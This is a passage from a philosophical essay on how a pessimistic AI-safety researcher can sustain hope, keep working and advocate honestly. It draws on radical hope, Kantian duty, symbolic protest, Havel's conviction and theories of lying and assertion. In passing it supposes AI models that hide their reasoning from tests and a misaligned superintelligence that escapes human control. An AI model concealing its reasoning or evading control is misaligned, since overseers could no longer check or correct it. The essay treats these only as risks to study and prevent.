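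According to the essay, even radical hope would probably not survive the worst cases. The Crow lost their concepts but kept the intellect, imagination and practical judgement that people need to make new ones. If people handed over those faculties as well, they would have nothing left to rebuild with. The essay therefore recommends protecting human concepts and practices now, for instance in classrooms and reading groups without digital technology, rather than hoping that something like them will reappear. This is sensible for anyone who thinks the loss can still be prevented. Plenty Coups had no way to stop the settlers, but the researcher thinks people could still stop a dangerous AI system. If she turned to adapting too early, she would give up something she might have saved.

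### Whether an undescribed good can guide decisions

Suppose the researcher divides her 97% into a 70% chance that everyone dies and a 27% chance that people live on under AI systems they can't control. She thinks those survivors would have a one-in-ten chance of building a life worth valuing, and somebody proposes a project that would raise this to one in five. The project would add

0.27 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.027,

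or 2.7 percentage points, to the chance of a good life after control is gone. Her test for hidden reasoning adds half a percentage point to the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Even if a good life without control is worth only a fifth as much as avoiding catastrophe, the two projects are about equally valuable.

These figures are invented, and the doubled chance of reaching the good life is a much worse figure than the others. She can run her test on AI models and see whether it works, but she can't check whether a project has doubled anybody's chance of reaching the good life if she can't say what that life would consist of.

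She can make more progress by asking what people would need no matter what the good life turned out to be. They would have to be alive and in touch with one another, remember what they used to value, and be able to learn and to undo their mistakes. Plenty Coups's policies make sense by this test, since land, schooling and a tribe that stayed together would be useful in almost any Crow future. Similarly, a government that wanted to let AI systems decide court cases could keep training enough human judges to take the work back. But each of these aims is easy to describe, and people could adopt all of them without radical hope.

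Radical hope adds a willingness to stop measuring the future by the old standards. A chief who thought only a warrior's life was worth living would have had no reason to send anybody to university. An economist who thought only paid work gave life meaning might likewise spend everything on preserving jobs nobody needs. Radical hope would let the economist consider other ways a life could have meaning.

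Radical hope doesn't help people choose when two things that could be necessary for the unknown good conflict. For example, AI systems might offer to keep everyone fed and healthy if people gave up any say in government. Accepting would keep people alive, refusing might keep them free, and either survival or freedom could be necessary for the unknown good. People would have to choose on other grounds, such as whether they could survive refusing and whether they could change their minds later.

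### Climate writers who think it is too late

Some writers on climate change already address their readers as survivors of a collapse. Thaler (2023), in *Eco-Miserabilism and Radical Hope*, discusses Roy Scranton and the Dark Mountain collective, who have similar outlooks. Scranton has written that "this civilization is already dead" and that people need hospice care more than politics. Andreas Malm, who defends sabotage as a climate tactic, accuses such writers of treating a probable disaster as certain. If enough people believe them and stop trying to cut emissions, disaster becomes more likely. Malm compares them to people who said in the eighteenth century that slavery had lasted too long for anyone to abolish it.

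Thaler grants that quitting activism helps those who want to carry on as usual, but thinks Malm is wrong to see no hope in these writers. Scranton also says that humanity "can survive and adapt" if it accepts its limits, and wants people to build cultural "arks" that would preserve the memory of human experience. On Thaler's reading, Scranton declares the present order dead to make room for another whose form nobody can know. Thaler compares this to the campaign to abolish prisons, whose supporters can say exactly what should go without a detailed plan for what would replace it. *Ecological Finitude as Ontological Finitude* also argues that radical hope is the right response to ecological collapse, quoting Lear's description of it as a commitment to "the bare possibility" that something good will emerge.

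Thaler admits to reading these authors against much of what they say. Part of the case is that they must have a hope that would answer the charge of fatalism, because they want to escape it. But people often reject charges that are true of them. Scranton's remark about surviving and adapting is better evidence. It looks like radical hope, since he thinks the survivors will have to live in a way they have yet to invent.

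Scranton and Yudkowsky sound alike, though their views are nearly opposite. Scranton thinks nothing can prevent the catastrophe but hopes for something after it, whereas Yudkowsky expected nothing after it but kept insisting that people could improve the odds of preventing it. The difference comes partly from the two dangers. Every fraction of a degree of warming matters, so even if governments miss all their targets, there will be people left and something for them to do. But a misaligned superintelligence might leave no one. Thaler also criticises the climate writers for treating the end of a civilisation based on fossil fuels and the end of the human species as the same thing. People who quote a single p(doom) for extinction and loss of control can make the same mistake, which matters because only loss of control leaves room for radical hope.

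### Mourning humanity in advance

Lear later took up extinction itself in *Imagining the End* (2022), which begins with a joke from a lecture on climate change. During the discussion, a young academic stood up and said, "Let me tell you something: we will not be missed!" The audience laughed. In the essay that became the first chapter, Lear tries to explain why anyone would find this funny.

The joke implies that human beings have behaved so badly that nobody would miss them. Lear thinks people can enjoy it because they imagine themselves as the judge and briefly forget that they are also the condemned. But if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to miss anyone. When a bad man dies in a western, the townspeople may not miss him, but they still mourn others. Franz (2023), in *The Need for Mourning*, calls the end of all mourning "the loss of loss itself". This is a worse loss than the one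 Plenty Coups faced. He saw Crow life become meaningless to the people living it, but others, including later members of the tribe, could still ask what it had meant.

Lear proposes that people who fear extinction should mourn in advance, rather than turn to radical hope, by keeping in mind the generosity, courage and creativity that would disappear from the universe. He regards the joke as a refusal to mourn, and thinks this refusal adds to despair. People then mistake their despair for truthfulness, as though only someone without hope were brave enough to face the facts. He also suspects that despair satisfies a wish to get the end over with, so that people no longer have to bear the anxiety of not knowing.

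Lear relies on Freud and a close reading of one joke, and he admits that he can't prove the young academic's outlook wrong. Franz thinks Lear reads too much into the joke, because he also hears in it a worry about the end of democracy, which nothing in the remark suggests. The joker may just have been tired of solemn lectures. Lear also says he isn't competent to judge how real any of the threats are, and his diagnosis is not evidence about how likely they are. If the researcher discovered that part of her liked being the one who faces facts, she would have a reason to check her 97% estimate, but the discovery alone wouldn't justify lowering it.

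His proposal suits her in one respect, because it doesn't require her to expect anything. She can grieve over what a catastrophe would destroy while giving it whatever probability her evidence supports, and the grief may remind her why she works on preventing it. But people usually mourn what they can no longer save, so if she began to grieve for humanity as though it had already died, she might drift into fatalism without changing her 3% estimate. Lear's own version leaves less room for this, since he objects to the joke partly because it suggests that it is too late for people to do anything of value.

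## Reasons to keep working that do not depend on success

A researcher who mourned humanity as though it had already died would have no hope left. She might still go to work, but it is less clear that she would have a good reason to. The researcher who gives survival a 3% chance has a good reason, because she thinks her test adds half a percentage point to that chance. Her deskmate thinks survival is impossible, so he can't hope for it even on the standard account of hope. However much he values survival, working toward it has no expected value for him. Some philosophers think people can have reasons to act that don't depend on success. These might give him a reason to stay, and might help her through the weeks when she can't believe her test improves the odds.

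### A duty to pursue what may never happen

In his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), translated into English as *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, Kant argued that people must work for perpetual peace even though it may never come. He thought that reason forbids war, so people have a duty to end it. They must act as if perpetual peace were real, without having to believe that it will come. For Kant this meant setting up the form of government most likely to bring peace, perhaps a republic in every state. The duty holds however improbable peace looks, as long as nobody can prove it impossible.

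Taken literally, Kant's supposition has the same fault as accepting the outcome claim, because a government that took peace for granted would have no reason to negotiate. But Kant also describes it as an assumption that peace is *practicable*, and a government that thinks it can achieve peace does have a reason to negotiate. The matching assumption about AI is that people can still prevent a catastrophe. The researcher already believes that, so Kant isn't asking her to assume anything she doubts.

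Her deskmate does doubt it, but he hasn't demonstrated that survival is impossible, so on Kant's view he still has the duty. He would have to work from a premise he thinks false, as the defence lawyer does. Even a proof might not release him. If he proved that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a superintelligent system, he could stop looking for a guarantee, but people could still refuse to build the system. He would also have to prove that they can't refuse, and such a proof is hard to imagine.

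Kant calls perpetual peace "impracticable" earlier in the book, because a union of states that covered the world would be too large to govern. He argues that the duty to pursue peace still holds because states can keep moving closer to it, for instance through a voluntary congress that settles their disputes. Twenty years without war are better than ten, even if war then returns. Avoiding extinction doesn't come in degrees like this. People can only make survival more probable, and the deskmate thinks they can't do even that.

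A duty that ignores probability can't help anyone choose between causes. Nobody has shown that ending poverty, curing dementia or making AI safe is impossible. If each is a duty as long as it is possible, a researcher still doesn't know which to work on, and the obvious way to decide is to ask where she could do the most good. Kant's duty is more useful for ruling things out. He rejects the excuse that people may commit an injustice now to establish justice more securely later, and he wants gradual reform instead of violent overthrow, so nobody could use his view of duty to defend a desperate scheme.

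### Protest that will change nothing

People usually protest against a wrong to stop it, to prevent another, or at least to trouble somebody's conscience. In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (1991, first published in 1979), Hill considers cases where there is no reasonable hope of doing any of these and the protester may suffer for speaking. Some people feel that "one cannot stand silently by". Others call such a protest foolish and suspect that the protester only wants to look morally pure. Hill defends symbolic protest by arguing that people can admire it for the values it expresses, whatever results it was meant to have.

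*Symbolic Value* (Adams 1997) suggests that expressing a value matters because a large part of being good is being *for* good things and *against* bad ones, and it is hard to be against something if you never show it. Its example is Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German pastor who had publicly opposed the Nazis in the 1930s. In June 1940 Bonhoeffer was in a seaside café with a friend when the loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. The other customers jumped up and sang. Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute and whispered to his friend to do the same, because they would now have to run risks for very different things. He was turning from protest to conspiracy, and the Nazis later executed him for his part in a plot to kill Hitler.

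Adams admires Bonhoeffer but would like his life story better if he had not given the Nazi salute. Refusing would probably have achieved nothing, yet most people would have admired it. Adams adds that someone who hides her opposition for years, even for good reasons, may start to doubt that she is really opposed.

This fits some choices that people in AI face. Suppose an AI company asks an engineer to help train a model that he thinks will kill everyone. If he refuses and tells his managers why, he has rejected what they are doing, even if the company replaces him the same day. It would make perfect sense for the deskmate to do this even if he had no chance of preventing the catastrophe.

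It makes much less sense for him to build a test for hidden reasoning, even to express his opposition to the catastrophe, which he could do more quickly by protesting. Adams allows that trying to bring about good results can express love of the good. But a doctor who prescribes a drug she knows is useless doesn't show much concern for her patient. Likewise, building the test expresses concern for people only because it might protect them, and he is certain that it won't.

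Protest also needs an audience. Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, argues that hopeless resistance can be justified when it is a fitting response to a wrong, as thanks are to kindness. It must be proportionate to the wrong, strong enough to express a proper rejection of it, and aimed at whoever is responsible. By this standard, a public refusal to work for an AI company can be a fitting protest, but a technical report that nobody reads can't. Flanigan thinks fitting protest is more than merely permitted but not required, so an engineer who resigned quietly to avoid a lawsuit has not necessarily done wrong.

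The researcher has to be more careful about protest than her deskmate because she has more to lose by it. Adams thinks a realistic chance of achieving something important should usually come before a purely symbolic act. If Bonhoeffer had a unique chance to make a coup succeed by posing as a Nazi, refusing the salute would have been irresponsible. Similarly, if the researcher denounced a company and lost access to the models she needs for her test, she might give up her half a point for a gesture. Adams doesn't say how good a chance has to be to count as realistic. He thinks Bonhoeffer's prospects were worse than Bonhoeffer could believe, which is a reason for the researcher to ask now and then whether her access is still achieving anything.

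### Honour and the Warsaw Ghetto

In April 1943, Jews in the Warsaw Ghetto took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to the death camp at Treblinka. They knew they were almost certain to die. One of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history".

The philosopher Daniel Statman used the uprising to expose a problem in the ethics of self-defence. Many philosophers hold that people may harm an attacker only if this has a reasonable chance of averting the attack. *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth, 2022) sets out Statman's argument that this rule has a shocking implication. Because the fighters had no real chance of saving their lives, self-defence would not justify their killing German soldiers. Statman answers that the victims also faced a second threat. An attacker who treats people as mere objects threatens their honour as well as their lives, and resisting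 always succeeds in defending their honour, even if they all die.

Hereth objects that, on this view, if people in the ghetto kept their honour by fighting, then those who didn't fight lost theirs and should presumably have felt ashamed. The same would be true of a rape victim who didn't struggle. Statman could reply that victims keep their honour either way, but then nobody needed to use violence to protect it, and the justification fails. Hereth seems right that neither option is acceptable.

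Flanigan keeps the attractive part of Statman's view without this consequence. The fighters were rejecting what the Germans were doing to them, and they could do that without defending something their neighbours had lost. Flanigan's example is Frederick Douglass, who fought a notorious "slave breaker" called Covey while still enslaved. Douglass told Covey that he meant to resist "come what might", because Covey had treated him like a brute for six months and he would stand it no longer.

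The researcher doesn't need Statman's argument to justify her work, since building a test harms nobody, but she might still use his idea of a goal that people can achieve while failing at their main one. Yudkowsky's dignity, which he measures in log odds of survival, isn't such a goal, because people earn it only by improving those odds. Her deskmate can't earn any, but he can keep his honour by refusing to help build the systems he fears. This gives him a reason to avoid certain jobs, but not much of a reason to do the one he has.

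The AI case also differs from the ghetto in two ways. The fighters could expect somebody to survive and write the three lines, whereas extinction would leave no historians. And the Germans meant to degrade and murder them, whereas most AI developers intend no such thing, however reckless they may be. The second difference counts strongly against treating the uprising as a precedent for violence against developers. Even on Statman's account, force would have to be the least harmful way of protecting one's honour, and people who fear AI can still speak, strike and vote.

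### Pessimism without fatalism

Climate activists often expect to fail, and the philosopher Mara van der Lugt thinks this can make them better activists. *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025) argues that people should avoid fatalism, not pessimism, and should strive for change while expecting nothing more than the knowledge that they did their moral duty. Van der Lugt's earlier essay *Pessimism* describes a pessimist as someone who refuses to take progress for granted and who expects nothing in particular, rather than the worst. That is milder than a 97% credence in catastrophe, but the book's argument also covers people who do expect to lose.

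Van der Lugt distinguishes two kinds of hope, named after the green and blue versions of G. F. Watts's painting *Hope*. Green hope depends on some confidence that things will go well. Blue hope, as Rochelle (2025) explains it in *Espérer à l'ère de la crise climatique*, comes from a sense that "it had to be done". She also draws on Lear's radical hope, but thinks people facing climate change, unlike the Crow, already know what they have to do.

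The idea of blue hope owes a good deal to Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president. In interviews from 1985 and 1986, when communist rule still looked immovable, he described hope as an ability to work for something because it is good, and not just because it might succeed (Havel, 1990, *Disturbing the Peace*). He called it "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out". This differs from hope on the standard account, and "conviction" might be a better word for it, since a person can be certain that an action makes sense without thinking that it could bring about what she wants.

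An action can make sense regardless of how it turns out in two ways. First, it can be worth doing whatever its chances of success. A dissident who publishes a true account of an unfair trial has told the truth, even if the government lasts another century. Second, it can be a good bet. The researcher's test has a one-in-five chance of working, so she is right to try it even if it fails. But the test is worth trying only because of that chance, and at odds of zero it would be a mistake. Havel's description applies fully to the dissident. It applies to the researcher only as long as she thinks her test might work, and it doesn't apply to her deskmate's technical work at all.

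Critics of van der Lugt press this point. *Hope Without God?*, a review in the religious magazine *First Things*, argues that activists who believe it is too late are rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*, and that those who secretly believe otherwise aren't pessimists. This overlooks people who think success is unlikely but possible, such as the researcher, who expects catastrophe but is looking for a way to prevent it. The deck chair comparison does fit her deskmate if he keeps working on the test.

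Van der Lugt's practical answer is that every cut in emissions still reduces suffering, but neither this nor Scranton's hope for survivors carries over to extinction. Mares (2025), in *Imagine Sisyphus happy*, reports that Van der Lugt herself rejects the popular comparison between climate change and a comet, because climate change "is not the kind of catastrophe that is immediate or total". This leaves her other argument, that acting rightly has a meaning of its own. Her model is Dr Rieux in Albert Camus's novel *The Plague*, who treats the sick because it is his duty, though he has little hope of saving them. But even Rieux has patients in front of him, and he can do a lot for them even if he can't cure them.

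Rochelle objects to treating pessimism as a virtue. If pessimism is an estimate based on evidence, it is just good reasoning and deserves no special praise. If it is a habit of expecting the worst whatever the evidence, it makes people see less clearly. The same applies to p(doom). The researcher isn't brave for saying 97%, though she may need courage to act on it. Rochelle suggests that van der Lugt could be describing a group of virtues, such as moral courage and intellectual honesty.

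Van der Lugt also claims that pessimists keep going longer than optimists. New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness* quotes her description of optimistic activism as "quick to burn up, quick to burn out", because it needs regular victories. Her claim is plausible, and her example of Greta Thunberg fits it, but well-known activists are a poor sample because pessimists who gave up after a year seldom become famous.

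### Feeling noble and doing good

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, will be suspicious of these reasons. In 2003 about 1.5 million people marched in London against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the war anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Parry thinks the march was still worthwhile. LSE's *What's the Point of Protest?* (2023), a reply to Parry, agrees that a protest can be worthwhile without visibly changing policy, but disputes his explanation of why. A consequentialist could object that the marchers showed where they stood but didn't help anyone who died in the war, and that they had little to be proud of if they could have done something more effective instead.

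Adams admits that it would be selfish to always put the symbolic value of one's own life above results. But he denies that people care only about what others can do for them. They also want to know who is on their side, as anyone knows who has been attacked while a friend stayed silent. This is why a protest can matter to the people it fails to help, as long as they hear about it.

The researcher can check her own motives fairly easily. Suppose someone offers her a dull job checking the wording of a safety regulation. The work would add a percentage point to the chance of survival, but nobody would ever hear about it. If she turns it down to keep making speeches, the consequentialist is right about her motives.

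A better reply to the consequentialist is that, as Flanigan notes, people often can't tell at the time whether their resistance is futile. Douglass had every reason to think that Covey would win in the end, but Covey never harmed him again. His story shows that someone who fought only when the odds looked good would sometimes miss a fight she could win. It doesn't show that fights that look hopeless usually go well, since readers know the story partly because Douglass won.

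This matters for the researcher because her estimates change so much. Suppose that after a bad month she decides her work adds nothing, when in fact it would have added half a point. If results are her only reason to work, she quits, and the expected loss is forty million lives. If she also feels that she ought to be doing this work, she may stay until her judgement recovers. A consequentialist can welcome that sense of duty for its results. Havel would probably say that this gets the order wrong, and that people can't keep up a conviction they value only as a precaution against their own bad moods. He may be right, but the researcher can work both for the results and out of duty.

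A sense of duty can also keep people at work when they should stop. "It had to be done" would be a terrible reason to continue a project that had turned out to do harm. The researcher's conviction helps keep her in the field through a bad month, but she still needs her unreliable estimates to choose which project to work on.

### What is still worth doing

The deskmate thinks nobody can prevent the catastrophe, but he may still think people can postpone it, because the difference claim he denies is only about whether it happens.

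Delay can be worth a surprising amount. Suppose that people alive today would live another forty years on average if there were no catastrophe. Raising the chance of survival by half a percentage point then gives each of them, on average,

0.005 × 40 years = 0.2 years,

or about 73 days. Now suppose that a different project would postpone the catastrophe without changing its probability. The researcher thinks there is a 97% chance that it is coming, so the project would have to postpone it by 73 ÷ 0.97, or about 75 days, to give people the same amount of extra life. Over eight billion people, that comes to about 1.6 billion years. Her deskmate thinks that her test is worth nothing, but on his own view a delay of 75 days would be worth slightly more than it is on hers.

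The comparison leaves out future generations, who exist only if people survive, and counting them would favour her test by a huge margin. It also assumes that nobody uses the extra time well. If researchers did, a delay could raise the chance of survival too, which is one reason people with very different estimates of that chance can support the same campaign for a pause.

People can also reduce harm along the way. AI systems can do serious damage without killing everyone, for instance by helping criminals break into hospital computers, and someone who prevents this has helped the patients whatever happens ten years later. Van der Lugt, quoted in New Humanist, holds that even after points of no return people will have a "duty to prevent what suffering we can". If people lost control of AI but survived, they would have a great deal of this work to do. These reasons do depend on success, but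 on success at something the deskmate could achieve. He would do better to move to one of these projects than to stay on the test out of loyalty.

Delay can also do harm, because an AI system that turned out to be safe might have cured diseases in the meantime. At 3%, the researcher can give this little weight, and her deskmate can ignore it. Somebody who thinks catastrophe has only a 5% chance would expect a delay to lead to preventable deaths in nineteen cases out of twenty, and would want to know how much it reduced the risk of catastrophe before supporting it.

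## Whether advocacy without belief is dishonest

The researcher deceives nobody by working on a test she expects to fail. But if she campaigns for a pause in AI development, she has to ask other people for votes, money or time, and they rely on what she tells them. Someone who later learned of her 3% estimate might accuse her of recruiting people for an effort she never believed would succeed.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

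The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the most widely accepted definition of lying. A liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, where the guards catch him, but the prisoner still lied because he believed his statement was false.

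The main dispute is about whether lying requires an intent to deceive. *Lying and Deception* reports that several philosophers think it doesn't. For example, a thief might deny a theft to people who have all watched a video of it, knowing that none will believe him.

The usual definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that her statement is false, while an older one by the philosopher Isenberg requires only that she not believe it. This smaller difference in wording matters more for the researcher. Suppose she tells a donor that parliament will pass a new AI law, when she thinks the chance is even. She is lying only on Isenberg's definition, because she doesn't believe her statement but doesn't believe that it is false either. The same is true of much advocacy without belief. Isenberg's definition seems better here, because the donor comes away with a false idea of what she thinks.

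People can also mislead each other with true statements. In one example from the encyclopedia, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but Mary also had a date with him the night before. On the usual definition she has misled John without lying, though some philosophers count any statement meant to deceive as a lie.

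On the usual definition of lying, nobody can lie by staying silent unless the silence is an agreed signal. The psychologist Paul Ekman disagrees, and counts withholding information as lying if the aim is to deceive. Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, takes the middle position that deliberate withholding is deception when it leads the other person to a false conclusion. If the researcher hands out leaflets that explain a law and don't mention her odds, her readers may draw no conclusion about the odds. But if a donor says, "So you think we'll probably make it," and she smiles and says nothing, she has deceived the donor by Ellin's test.

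### What a person needs in order to assert something

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a person to assert a claim, that is, to put it forward as true. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright, 2021) surveys the main answers. Timothy Williamson's answer, the best known and one of the strictest, is that people should assert only what they know. Kent Bach thinks belief is enough, because a sincere speaker is one who believes what she says. Jennifer Lackey thinks good reasons can be enough even without belief. Her example is a creationist teacher who teaches her class about evolution without believing in it.

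One argument for Williamson's rule comes from lotteries. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), a ticket holder who knows only the odds can't properly say "My lottery ticket lost", however small her chance of winning was. If that is right, the researcher can't properly say "AI will kill us all" either, because her 97% confidence is lower than the ticket holder's. She can say that it probably will. So the strictest rule forbids the flat prediction of doom as well as the encouraging statements for which pessimists are usually accused of dishonesty. The prediction wouldn't be a lie, though, since she doesn't think it is false.

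*Norms of Assertion* notes that everyone in the debate thinks it legitimate to break these rules when somebody's life is at stake. That exception applies when breaking the rule would help to save the life, so it doesn't let a campaigner say anything she likes just because she believes that eight billion lives are at stake. One campaigner's false cheerfulness is unlikely to save anybody, and it could easily do harm if journalists found out what she really thought. Even if the exception did apply, it would justify her lie without making it honest.

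### The charge against the researcher

The accusation that she is insincere can be put as an argument:

1. Anyone who advocates a course of action asserts that it will help.
2. A sincere assertion requires belief.
3. The researcher gives survival a 3% chance, so she doesn't believe that the action will help.
4. So her advocacy is insincere.

The trouble is that "help" is ambiguous. If it means that the action will prevent catastrophe (the outcome claim), the third premise is true but the first is false, since somebody who campaigns for lower speed limits doesn't assert that nobody will die on the roads. If it means that the campaign will win (a project claim), the first premise is still false, since people who ask for signatures on a petition don't promise that it will succeed, and most signers know that petitions usually fail.

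The first premise is plausible only if "help" means that the action would make catastrophe less likely. Anyone who advocates a law as protection against catastrophe commits herself to the claim that it would help in this sense. But that claim is a form of the difference claim, which the researcher believes, so the third premise is false on this reading. The argument looks sound only because "help" means something different in the third premise than in the first.

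It does work against her deskmate, who thinks that nothing can prevent the catastrophe. He can mislead people even if he makes requests instead of statements. "Please support this law" can't be a lie, because it doesn't state anything, but people who hear it will assume that he thinks the law would do some good. If he presents the law as a way to prevent extinction, he is misleading them. He could honestly ask for support on the ground that the law might postpone the catastrophe.

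So the researcher can advocate sincerely, but that doesn't make everything she might say at a public meeting honest.

### Five things she might say

Someone might campaign for a law requiring AI companies to let outsiders test their models before release. She might think the law would lower the risk of catastrophe from 97% to 96%.

"This can still be prevented" is true as far as she can tell, because it adds little to the difference claim, though her deskmate would be lying if he said it. It is the right thing for her to say to an audience that suspects the fight is already over. It would mislead a journalist who had asked her how *likely* people are to prevent it, because the journalist would expect an answer to that question and would probably infer that the odds are decent, much as John inferred that Mary had not seen Valentino.

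She also believes that "this law would lower the risk", and she can explain why. Whether the statement misleads depends on how large an effect her audience assumes. Colleagues who know her views will assume that it is small. A legislator who is choosing between this law and a much stricter one may assume that it is large, vote for the milder law and consider the problem solved. The statement would mislead that legislator unless she added that the law is nowhere near enough. If she were only 70% sure that the law would lower the risk at all, she should also add "probably".

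"We have a fighting chance" is harder to judge, because there is no agreed probability for a fighting chance. If a surgeon told a patient she had one, and the patient later learned that the surgeon had put it at 3%, she would probably feel deceived. The public would too if a researcher with the same estimate said it at a public meeting, so it is misleading there. It is a lie if the researcher herself thinks the phrase means much better odds than 3%. Colleagues who know her estimate would understand only that she means to keep going.

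"I am hopeful" is a report about her own feelings. In Kwong's sense of "hopeful", it might be true one week and a lie the next, and nobody else could tell. Even when it is true, it can mislead television viewers, who will probably think she expects things to turn out well. She could say instead that she hopes people will survive but doesn't expect it.

If she tells a public meeting "We will get through this" and means it as a forecast, she is lying, because she is 97% confident that it is false and wants people to believe it. She can't defend it as announcing a decision either, since survival isn't up to her in Marušić's sense. But people don't always hear these words as a forecast. The encyclopedia describes a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor, "Madam is not at home." If both understand this to mean that it isn't a good time to see her, the servant isn't lying. A team leader who says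 "We will get through this" at two in the morning, to colleagues who all know her p(doom), is relying on a similar understanding. Her eight-year-old child doesn't share it, so saying the same thing to the child is a lie, though many parents would forgive it.

Campaigners might claim that everyone knows not to take speeches literally. That is plausible for "We will win" at a rally, but much less so when an AI researcher speaks about AI, because the audience has often come to hear a forecast from someone who understands the technology.

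### Speakers who don't have to believe what they say

Some philosophers think the standard for proper assertion depends on the setting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*. People already accept that speakers in a few settings may not believe what they say, and the researcher might hope campaigning is one of those settings.

Everyone in court knows that a barrister's job is to argue for her client, so jurors don't treat her speech as evidence of what she believes. But if she thought her client did it and told the jury "My client did not do it", wanting them to believe her, her statement would still fit the usual definition of a lie. She can avoid this by arguing that the prosecution hasn't proved its case, which she can believe even if she thinks he did it. A witness, however, is expected to tell the court what she herself knows or thinks. When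 a news programme invites the researcher on as an expert, she is much more like a witness than a barrister.

Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, defends philosophers who argue for views they don't think are true. Able people disagree about many philosophical questions, and a philosopher who takes this disagreement seriously may lose confidence in her own answer. Barnett thinks she can still hold her view sincerely if the arguments seem to her to support it when she sets aside what other philosophers think. Barnett calls this attitude a disagreement-insulated inclination.

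Advocacy without belief can be useful to a group. Suppose five people solve logic problems by majority vote, and one of them is right 90% of the time and the others 75% of the time, independently of one another. The team is right 90% of the time if everyone copies the best member, but about 93% of the time if each member votes for the answer she reached herself. So a weaker member should vote for her own answer even after the best member has voted the other way and she thinks her answer is probably wrong.

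Barnett defends advocacy without belief only in certain roles. In his example, Gavin is a policy expert who thinks a policy would do good, while most other experts think it would do harm. In past disagreements like this, Gavin has usually been wrong. On a committee of experts, he should still argue for the policy, because the others can point out his mistakes and might learn something if he is right. If he is the governor and can enact the policy alone, he should veto it.

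The researcher could rely on Barnett's argument when, for example, she defends an unpopular method of testing models at a workshop. But a minister who asks for her advice needs to know what she thinks after taking other experts into account, because the minister may act on it without a committee to catch her errors. The argument also doesn't justify her saying "We will get through this", because setting other people's opinions aside would probably make her more pessimistic. She reached her 3% by reading the arguments herself, and many serious people give better odds.

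Plakias (2022), in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, goes further and argues that philosophers don't have to believe what they publish. A paper gives readers the argument itself, and journals usually don't tell reviewers who wrote it, so the author's belief shouldn't matter. Requiring belief would also favour the overconfident. Plakias imagines Rayna, an insecure young philosopher who publishes a correct argument and loses faith in it when critics reply, but keeps defending it because her job depends on it. Plakias thinks the profession should have room for people like her.

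Sarıhan (2023), in *Problems with publishing philosophical claims we don't believe*, disputes the paper in which Plakias first defended this view. According to Plakias, Sarıhan objects that an author who doubts her own argument normally has a reason, and that if the reason bears on the argument, she is withholding evidence from her readers. Will Fleisher proposes a compromise in which an author needn't believe a claim she puts forward to start a debate, but must believe one she expects readers to take on trust. Plakias answers that the same claim can serve both purposes. An expert may read a sentence in an encyclopedia as an invitation to argue, while a student takes it as fact.

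This is a good objection to a rule for philosophy journals, but it makes things worse for a campaigner. When the researcher says a law would lower the risk, a specialist may want to argue with her, while most voters can only decide whether to trust her. If the same statement reaches both, she should meet the standard the voters need. Plakias says that readers trust authors to have read the literature and used reliable sources, but don't rely on what the authors believe. That can't be true of "I am hopeful", because the sentence is only about her state of mind.

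Dang and Bright make a similar case for scientists. Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consist mostly of pairs of particles. In 1908 he wrote to *Nature* of an "experimental proof" that gamma rays are material. In a private letter two years later he called his theory only the best model available and added, "I have no right to claim more." The theory was false, and much of the evidence at the time was against it. But his dispute with Charles Barkla, who thought that X-rays were waves, led to valuable research, and both men later won Nobel Prizes. The conflict between their results helped physicists discover that the two had been working with X-rays of different energies.

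Bragg's letter may show cautious belief rather than disbelief, so he is a weaker example than Dang and Bright suggest, but their general argument doesn't depend on him. Science makes progress when people pursue rival ideas and publish what they find, and at most one of several rival ideas can be right. Dang and Bright therefore propose that a scientist may publish a conclusion if her latest study and the literature her field expects her to consult would by themselves justify believing it. She may do so even if she has other reasons to doubt it, such as knowing how often results in her field turn out to be wrong.

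Dang and Bright don't apply their standard to statements made to policy-makers and the general public, which they say people properly hold to a different one. Suppose a researcher's test for hidden reasoning does well in its first trial, though she still doubts that it will work on larger models. By their standard, she could publish a paper concluding that the test detects hidden reasoning. Other specialists would know how to read it and could try to prove her wrong. If she told a minister the same thing, the minister might let a company release a dangerous model because the test had found no hidden reasoning in it.

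These defences all depend on listeners knowing that the speaker may not believe what she says, and being able to examine her reasons or hear from someone who has. Public warnings about AI seldom meet these conditions. Most readers can't judge the technical arguments and don't know that the writer may not believe the warning. Opponents do reply in public, but readers who can't judge the arguments have to decide whom to trust, which is harder if neither side believes what it says. A televised debate with assigned sides would meet the conditions better if the presenter told viewers that the sides were assigned.

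In public, the researcher should state as true only what she believes. This restricts her little, because she believes that people can still prevent the catastrophe and that the law would lower the risk. It would be more restrictive for someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone but wants to frighten people into action by saying that it will.

### How arguing for a side changes what people believe

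A person who argues for something she doubts may stop doubting it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested this at four international debating competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The organisers of these competitions assign sides at random, whereas in ordinary politics people who argue for a policy usually believed in it beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether arguing changed their minds.

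The study covered 473 debaters from 58 countries and 19 motions, on subjects such as free movement in the European Union and breaking up technology companies. Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for fifteen minutes, and filled in one survey just before the debate, which lasted about an hour, and another after it. In both surveys, they estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true, choosing from statements whose truth would be convenient for one side. They also estimated how likely the side proposing the motion was to win most of the *other* debates on it, which measured confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize. Finally, the debaters divided some money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion.

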